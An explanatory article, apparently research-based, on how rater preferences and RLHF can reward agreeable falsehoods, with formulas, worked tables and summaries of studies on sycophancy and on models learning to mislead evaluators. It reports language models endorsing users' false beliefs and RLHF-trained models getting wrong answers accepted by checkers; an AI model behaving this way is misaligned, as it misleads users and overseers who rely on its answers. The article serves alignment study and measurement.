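# Separating rater satisfaction from rater-confirmed correctness in preference data

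## What is the difference between liking an answer and confirming that it is correct?

Preference data are records of which answers people chose, or how highly they rated them. Companies use these records to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They assume that people tend to choose better answers, which is often true, but people also choose answers for being polite, confident or long, or for agreeing with what they already believed. The record usually leaves out the reason for the choice, so training can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one because the rater liked the wrong one better.

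An agreeable falsehood is a wrong answer that fits what the user believes or wants to hear. When raters reward such answers, training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Researchers have tried several ways of collecting feedback on whether an answer is correct, separately from whether someone liked it.

### How human feedback trains a model

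The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The language model then answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated answers in this last step,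 so the raters' habits reached the finished model through the reward model's scores.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

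When two answers have equal scores, the probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. The scores have no fixed zero point, so a reward of 3 means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to one with a reward of 2, not that the answer is correct or even good.

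The formula can also be used to work out scores from raters' choices. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a correct one. The scores that best fit their choices put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice, developers fit the reward model pair by pair, minimising a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer already leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13; if the rejected answer leads by 2, it is 2.13. The penalty depends on the scores and the rater's choice, not on which answer is correct, so when a rater picks the wrong answer, the reward model incurs a larger penalty for ranking the correct one first.

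The final optimisation seeks a high average reward while limiting how far the model changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original's, and a larger β means stronger pressure towards reward. Developers include the second term because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a language model under strong pressure can find answers that score well without being better. Lambert lists sycophancy among the common signs of such over-optimisation. The term restrains the size of the change, though, and does nothing to favour a move towards truth over an equally large move towards flattery.

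RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, without using rater preferences. Human preferences still matter for style and for the many questions that no program can check. Preference training does not always make answers less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Raters like many correct answers, and the difficulty arises when they like an incorrect answer or dislike a correct one.

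### Four quantities in one rating

Suppose a user with a prescription for diazepam, a sedative, writes that a couple of glasses of wine with it are surely fine. Answer A agrees in a friendly tone and suggests drinking slowly. Answer B warns that the combination is dangerous and advises against drinking at all. A rater, who may be the user or a paid contractor, has to choose between them.

Approval is how much the rater likes an answer overall, for whatever reason. For example, the user had hoped to drink at a party, feels reassured by answer A and scolded by answer B, and chooses A.

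Apparent correctness is the rater's impression, before any check, of whether an answer is right. Answer A looks right to the user because it is confidently worded and matches what they already believed. This impression can differ from approval, since another user might dislike answer B and still suspect that it is true.

Rater-confirmed correctness is a verdict that the rater gives after a stated check. A rater who reads the leaflet in the medicine's packet finds a warning about alcohol and marks answer A as wrong. The verdict is only as reliable as the check. A rater who instead asks a friend, and hears that the friend has often drunk alcohol with the medicine without trouble, will confirm A.

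Ground truth is the correct answer as fixed by a source independent of the rating, such as a test, an outcome or a panel of experts. Here the source can be public health guidance. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Drinking Alcohol While Using Other Drugs Can Be Deadly*, drinking within a few hours of taking a benzodiazepine, such as diazepam, can make it hard to breathe and can lead to early death. Answer A is an agreeable falsehood regardless of how many raters choose it.

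Ordinary rating forms do not separate liking an answer from confirming that it is correct. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale on which the top mark means "correct, clear, and notably helpful", so a rater who finds an answer clear and helpful but has not checked it must still pick a number. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. A rater who always reads the word in the same way will look consistent, so testing raters for consistency does not reveal these differences between raters. Choosing between two answers avoids the scale, but the chosen answer, as Lambert notes, is often just the better of the two, and sometimes both are wrong.

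What people reward also differs from what they say they value. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, participants scored the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100, close to the top of the list. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text-based proxies for the surveyed qualities. This shows that a single rating reflects much besides the qualities people name. It does not show that people preferred falsehoods, because the proxies are computed from an answer's wording and do not check its facts.

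The gap between how correct an answer seems and whether it is correct is easier to measure. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians sort GPT-3's answers to real medical questions into high and low accuracy, then showed answers to 96 laypeople without naming the source. The laypeople judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers, 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of doctors' answers valid. They were also about equally satisfied with the two groups of AI answers, rating them 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so 87% is not strictly the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and GPT-3 is an old model. However, newer models may not make errors easier for laypeople to spot, since their mistakes tend to be better written.

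A small classroom study provides similar evidence. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated the correctness of AI feedback on their physics solutions at 4.3 out of 5 when it was correct and 4.0 when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine students were in the group with wrong feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

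Checking an answer helps raters judge whether it is correct, but they still make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators extra for correct verdicts. Evaluators had three minutes with the source passage to check each answer to a reading question, and ten minutes to check each computer program, including by running their own tests. Before the model had any RLHF training, they accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers on the reading task and 30% of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues call these verdicts "human approval", but the evaluators were judging whether the answers were correct, not whether they liked them. Ground truth came from people who had worked without a time limit.

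### Counting false approvals

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct or rate as good. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and earns a reward for each answer the rater approves. The table compares the original ratings with the ratings after a method removes six false approvals.

| | Correct answers approved (of 80) | Wrong answers approved (of 20) | False approval rate | Wrong answers among all those rewarded |
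|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 60 | 14 | 14/20 = 70% | 14/74 = 19% |
| Six fewer false approvals | 60 | 8 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/68 = 12% |

Either of the last two columns can change while the other stays the same. If the model had given 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and raters had approved each kind at the original rates, the false approval rate would still be 70%, but 48% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. If stricter raters had instead approved 8 of the original 20 wrong answers but only 34 of the 80 correct ones, the false approval rate would fall to 40%, but wrong answers would still make up 19% of those rewarded. A low false approval rate therefore means little without the approval rate for correct answers.

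The measure also covers every kind of wrong answer, including mistakes that don't flatter the user. To isolate agreement, researchers can compute the reward tilt, which is the average reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward for answers that correct it.

### Where a method can succeed or fail

Four kinds of method aim to bring the reward closer to the truth. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the rater has seen the answer's consequences. Rater calibration tests, trains or weights raters so that their verdicts and stated confidence match how often they are right. Informed-rater methods supply evidence, critiques, time or expertise that an ordinary user lacks. Prediction scoring rewards people for accurate forecasts, using proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to people who state their true beliefs. When nobody knows the right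 answer, it compares their reports with other people's instead.

Researchers can test any of these at three stages. In the diazepam case, they can check whether raters now reject answer A, whether a reward model trained on the new verdicts scores B above A, and whether the finished language model warns the next user about a different sedative. Experiments on raters are the cheapest but provide the least evidence about the finished model. For instance, a reward model trained on better verdicts may still learn to favor a confident tone if most of the correct answers in its data had one.

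Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the people or AI systems that labelled them. But earlier experiments cited in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model when the two had different starting points. If the labels record preferences, a reward model can also achieve high accuracy by favouring the same agreeable falsehoods that raters prefer.

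Wen and colleagues trained language models against different rewards and measured how often people accepted the models' wrong answers. One reward model learned from evaluators who had judged answers and arguments with no time limit and instructions to do their best, which is more careful feedback than most training data contain. Training against it hardly made the language model correct more often, but new evaluators with three minutes each accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. With a reward model built from general user preferences, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, where passing two simple tests earned the reward, it rose from 30% to 48%. When the researchers used ground truth as the reward, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

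## How often do raters reward agreeable falsehoods?

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted many wrong answers, but not necessarily because those answers matched the evaluators' own views. Other researchers have studied the effect of agreement itself.

The measurements so far don't suggest that raters generally prefer falsehoods. When a user is wrong about a fact, independent raters usually prefer a correction that explains the mistake, and existing preference data favour unwarranted agreement only slightly. People prefer agreement more clearly when they ask for advice about their own lives, where there is often no fact to get wrong.

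### Early evidence from preference data

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for a preference for agreement in data that the company had used for training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features:

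P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers differ only in one feature, and its weight is 0.24, the answer with more of the feature has a 56% chance of being preferred.

No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage, so the crowdworkers seem to have favoured both truth and agreement, and agreement could decide the choice between otherwise similar answers. But the feature included agreement with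 users who were right, so it does not measure how often people chose a falsehood.

Sharma and colleagues tested that more directly with 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum", to hard ones, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". They measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. A language model wrote one paragraph refuting each claim and another defending it. The researchers told the model to make the defence deceptive and persuasive, and used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair, giving 1,330 judgements in all.

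The crowdworkers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because the falsehoods were unusually persuasive and the researchers had told the crowdworkers not to look anything up. But it was easier than real use in one way, since the crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no stake in defending them.

Sharma and colleagues also scored the answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above the full refutation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence about how the model treats truth, because the comparison was between a detailed paragraph and a single sentence. It does suggest that a correct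 answer can lose most comparisons if it offers no explanation.

### Sorting agreement by whether the user was right

Agreeing with a user is a problem only when the claim does not deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to sort users' claims into categories including valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and unverifiable. The model also rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flagged answers for inappropriate agreement if they endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correction.

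The Meta researchers applied this method to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public asked questions and voted on answers from two chatbots. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose the best of four answers, and the researchers paired the chosen answer with each of the other three.

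People tended to choose the more agreeable answer. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was deserved, though. When users made valid factual claims, the margins were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points respectively. The margins for inappropriate agreement were much smaller, as the table shows.

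| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the other answer did | Both or neither did | How often people preferred the inappropriate answer when only one was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 84.8% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 80.3% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 86.8% | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the two before "both or neither", is the closest available estimate of how often raters reward unwarranted agreement in real preference data. It would be 50% if raters ignored such agreement and close to zero if they reliably rejected it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 58% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.3 in favour of the inappropriate answer, and 55% to a gap of about 0.2. The answers in each pair also differ in length, style and other ways, so agreement may not be the reason for the gap. The category is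 also broader than agreeable falsehoods, as it includes answers that endorse users' unrealistic opinions of themselves.

In all three datasets, raters rejected answers that strongly challenged a valid claim more consistently than answers that wrongly agreed with the user. When only one answer in a pair wrongly challenged the user this way, people chose the other answer 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. A model that cannot tell whether a user is right could therefore earn more reward, on average, by agreeing.

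The averages also combine topics with very different results. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, people favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters may have favoured agreement more because they were judging answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and raters.

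Some people clearly preferred to be challenged. Chatbot Arena voters who had made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. In Community Alignment, answers that validated people's unsupported claims about themselves lost by 7.7 points, which suggests that raters can dislike flattery. Yet among US participants in the same dataset, the more agreeable answer won by 10.1 points when the user made an invalid factual claim. That result is uncertain because it comes from only 375 comparisons, and each choice produced three of them. Still, it shows why an overall margin near zero cannot rule out a preference for agreeable falsehoods on particular subjects.

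All of these figures depend on the language model that graded the answers. Its judgements matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items. However, it flagged 42% of answers in the two-answer datasets as inappropriate agreement, compared with 31% and 32% for two other language models. Random grading errors would make the measured margins too small. If the grader instead tended to classify polite answers as endorsements, the margins could partly reflect a preference for politeness.

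### Ratings that miss a worse result

Chatbot Arena voters see two answers side by side, but ordinary users see only one and may never learn that a better one was possible. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these users' ratings reflect the harm done by a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes.

The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes trying to fix each of two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the two behaved similarly when the student had none. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, so they knew what was wrong and could measure how much each student's changes improved the program's predictions.

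With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement a full repair would have brought. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. The study was too small to rule out a modest preference in either direction, but the ratings did not come close to reflecting the gap in results.

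The students rated the sycophantic chatbot about as helpful as the corrective one. If a developer had used these ratings as a reward, the reward tilt would have been close to zero, and training would have done little to favour the corrective chatbot, even though it produced ten times the improvement. Students gave the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and they believed their program had improved more after using it. Asking about a specific result may therefore reveal differences that a general rating misses, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.04 for perceived improvement).

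Corrections can also lower a chatbot's rating when the user remains unconvinced. The corrective chatbot told one student, accurately, that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. The student disagreed, ignored the suggested fix and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. The student was trying to judge correctness but got it wrong because of the mistaken belief.

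### The accuracy-approval gap

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval of a more accurate assistant with approval of less accurate ones. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The baseline version had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic version was told to be supportive and raise disagreements very gently, and a strongly sycophantic one was told to agree with users even when they were wrong.

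The researchers asked each version questions from TruthfulQA and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for an incorrect answer. At the end, the objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions without any pressure, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to disagreement but had little effect on its general knowledge.

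The researchers then measured approval and task quality in two experiments, randomly assigning each participant to one version of the assistant. In the first, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. In the second, 198 people wrote two emails, asked the assistant for feedback and revised their drafts. A separate language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being shown which version each participant had used.

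| Assistant | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respect, compared with objective | Trust, compared with objective | Average gain in email quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | – | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | +0.52 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | no significant difference | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | no significant difference | +0.24 |

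Participants gave the objective assistant average scores of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The table shows slightly different gaps because the researchers adjusted them for other factors. People still rated the objective assistant well above the middle of the scale, but they did not rate it higher for being more accurate. Its feedback also did not lead to clearly better emails. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, final scores differed by less than 0.05 points between the four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

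Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on satisfaction, respect or trust, even though the strongly sycophantic one abandoned correct answers far more often. The baseline already sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions. People may value some agreement and gain little from more.

This study does not show that people preferred incorrect answers, because they rated discussions of policy questions that had no agreed answer. The researchers measured accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. The objective assistant may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so they could not determine which lowered the ratings.

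### Advice and moral judgement

An earlier set of experiments did separate tone from agreement, in conversations about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either defended or criticised their behaviour.

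In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, which was roughly half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the measure, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment with 801 people, and the increase in rated quality ranged from 9% to 15%.

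In the first experiment, half of the responses were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect rated quality, but taking the participant's side did. Friendliness alone is therefore less likely to explain why people prefer sycophantic assistants, at least in personal disputes.

However, the study compared approval with disapproval. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Presumably some participants had behaved reasonably and so had good reason to rate the chatbot lower for criticising them. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral responses as approval.

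In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

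Participants' reasons for their choice had more to do with how the conversation felt than with the advice. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Some participants seem to have recognised and wanted objectivity, but most wanted something else from the conversation.

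Another experiment by the same team supports this distinction. In it, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one reported more emotional support and validation, but about the same amount of practical information. Yet in a three-week study, participants rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful overall. People can evidently rate a conversation as more helpful because they feel understood, even if they have not learned more.

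These preferences are not necessarily mistakes. Someone who wants comfort after an argument may reasonably prefer a sympathetic listener, and a forum's verdict on who was at fault is not ground truth in the way a medical test is. Cheng and colleagues give a different reason for concern. They found that people who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, belief in being right rose by 25% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. A developer might want to discourage such responses, but could not identify them by checking factual accuracy alone.

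### The step from ratings to training

None of these experiments measures the problem directly. A decisive test would ask people who sincerely hold a false belief about a checkable fact to choose between an answer that endorses it and an equally well-written correction. Sharma and colleagues used checkable facts, but their raters did not necessarily hold the false beliefs. Bo and colleagues studied people who held mistaken beliefs, but those people never compared two answers to the same question. In the advice experiments, people chose or rated answers about their own lives, and researchers could rarely say which answer was correct.

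The effect on training is even less certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preference labels without training a model on them, so they did not test whether a 58% preference for inappropriate agreement would produce a sycophantic model. Raters' general preference for truthful answers might outweigh this preference. But most of the agreement that raters reward is with users who are right, and a reward model that cannot detect users' mistakes may learn to reward agreement with mistaken users too.

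## How does training turn a bias in ratings into a model that agrees too much?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight preference for inappropriate agreement, 58% at most. Even a preference this small can produce a model that agrees too often, because training keeps shifting the model towards whatever earns more reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens and tested part of their theory on public reward models.

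The analysis covers prompts in which a user states or implies a false belief. A model's sycophancy is the average probability that its answer agrees with that belief. Suppose that, before preference training, a model agrees with a certain false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters pick an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume that the answers differ in no other way that raters care about. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives agreeing answers a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

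### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

The final optimisation in RLHF, which balances reward against change from the original model, has a known exact solution:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is again the strength of the optimisation, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The process only changes how often the model gives each of its existing answers, by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

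In the example, the original odds of agreement are 30 to 70. Training at strength 1 multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises agreement to 39%. Training at strength 5 multiplies them by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total, which raises agreement to 76%. The raters' preference is the same in both cases. The table gives the results for other preferences, including the 58% found in HH-RLHF.

| How often raters pick the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 5 |
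|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 49% | 76% |
| 58% | +0.32 | 37% | 45% | 68% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 22% | 14% |

The same process reduces sycophancy when raters prefer answers that don't agree with the user. If they picked the agreeing answer 45% of the time, optimisation at strength 5 would cut agreement from 30% to 14%. Optimisation strengthens whichever preference is in the reward, so a developer cannot tell from the optimisation strength alone whether RLHF will make a model more or less sycophantic.

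These figures are not forecasts for a real model, because the formula assumes a model has reached the exact optimum using a reward learned from unlimited data, and real training only approximates both. The strength β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

### The condition for more agreement

Real answers differ in many ways, so some agreeing answers earn more than some corrections and less than others. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is then

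new agreement rate − original agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z,

where A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(β × reward) than the others. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. In the example at strength 1, the covariance is 0.105 and Z is 1.15, which gives the increase of 9 percentage points.

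When optimisation is weak, the change in agreement simplifies to roughly β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself, so agreement rises if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, which is the reward tilt for a single prompt.

Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with unusually high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Corrections earn 0.3 on average, and at optimisation strength 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. But at strength 2 it falls to 7%, because the model mostly gives the corrections that earn 3. Rare agreeing answers with very high rewards can have the opposite effect, and a developer who measured only the average reward would miss them.

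The effect also depends on how often the original model agrees. If it always corrects false beliefs, training has no agreeing answers to favour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts is largely protected, but that the protection weakens as the pressure grows. With the same 60% preference among raters, a model that starts at 1% agreement ends at 1.5% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 5.

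### Where the reward gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can show whether raters favour agreement. Many comparisons in preference data are instead between two agreeing answers or two corrections. A choice between two agreeing answers shows which one the rater prefers, but not whether agreeing answers in general should score above corrections, because adding the same amount to every agreeing answer's score would leave the predicted choice unchanged. The same is true of a choice between two corrections.

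The raters' bias is therefore the average, over mixed pairs, of

ln[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correction preferred)].

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model can fit them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap. A small part of a dataset may therefore determine whether training increases sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader flagged exactly one of the two answers as inappropriate agreement in only about 15% of pairs.

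Real reward models score answers by features that many answers share. If raters prefer the warmer of two corrections, the reward model may also raise its scores for agreeing answers that are warm. Other comparisons can therefore affect the gap indirectly. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of how it scores the others.

How often agreeing answers win does not determine the gap either. For example, nine agreeing answers in ten might be subtle and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatantly wrong and wins 1% of the time. Raters would then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average in the formula would be about −0.09. The reward would slightly favour corrections because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

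That hardly helps in this case, because with these numbers agreement falls only under extremely weak optimisation. It rises from 30% to 37% at strength 1 and to 75% at strength 5. The model stops giving the blatant falsehoods and gives the subtle ones more often. Raters who reliably reject obvious errors can therefore still train a model to make errors that are harder to spot.

People's choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least

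average bias − ε / [δ(1 − δ)],

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With the bias of 0.41 from the example and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the formula guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. Larger errors do not mean that the gap disappears, only that its direction is no longer certain. Shapira and colleagues constructed a set of four answers for which the average bias favours agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07.

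The theory does not explain why raters favour agreement. They may want to be kind to the user, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers another formal account, in which a model estimates how much agreement matters for reward using an oversimplified representation of human preferences. In this account too, training predictably produces sycophancy if the feedback rewards agreement more than honesty.

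### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

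For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences. The supportive answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the model's first answer. The three reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better.

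Corrections therefore received higher rewards on most prompts, which fits the finding that raters usually prefer a well-explained correction. But overall agreement can rise even if agreeing gets the higher reward on only a minority of prompts. Suppose 35% of prompts have the reward gap from the 60% example and the other 65% have the gap from the 45% example. At strength 5, average agreement rises from 30% to 36%, even though it falls on most prompts. The average also doesn't show that the model now agrees with false beliefs 76% of the time in the first group and 14% in the second.

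The estimate of 30% to 40% has some weaknesses. Answers written under an instruction to be supportive may have sounded more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap could reflect style. At least one question, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no false belief to correct. The reward models are also small by the standards of commercial developers, who mostly keep theirs private.

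The researchers then tested whether the direction of the tilt predicts the direction of change. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Increasing N optimizes more strongly for the reward, as increasing β does in training, but best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. If every agreeing answer in the example outscored every correction, even by a tiny amount, the chance of selecting an agreeing answer would be 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% with four answers.

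As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it had favoured correction. The test used answers from a different language model, so the bias was not limited to the answers on which the researchers had measured it. However, they used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers, so this result was likely from the start.

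A comparison of models before and after actual training provides more independent but more limited evidence. A version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic on these prompts than the version it started from. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and the researchers did not train matched models with and without biased ratings. Nobody has yet shown in a single experiment that a measured bias in raters produces a reward gap, which then produces a more sycophantic model.

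### Penalising agreement

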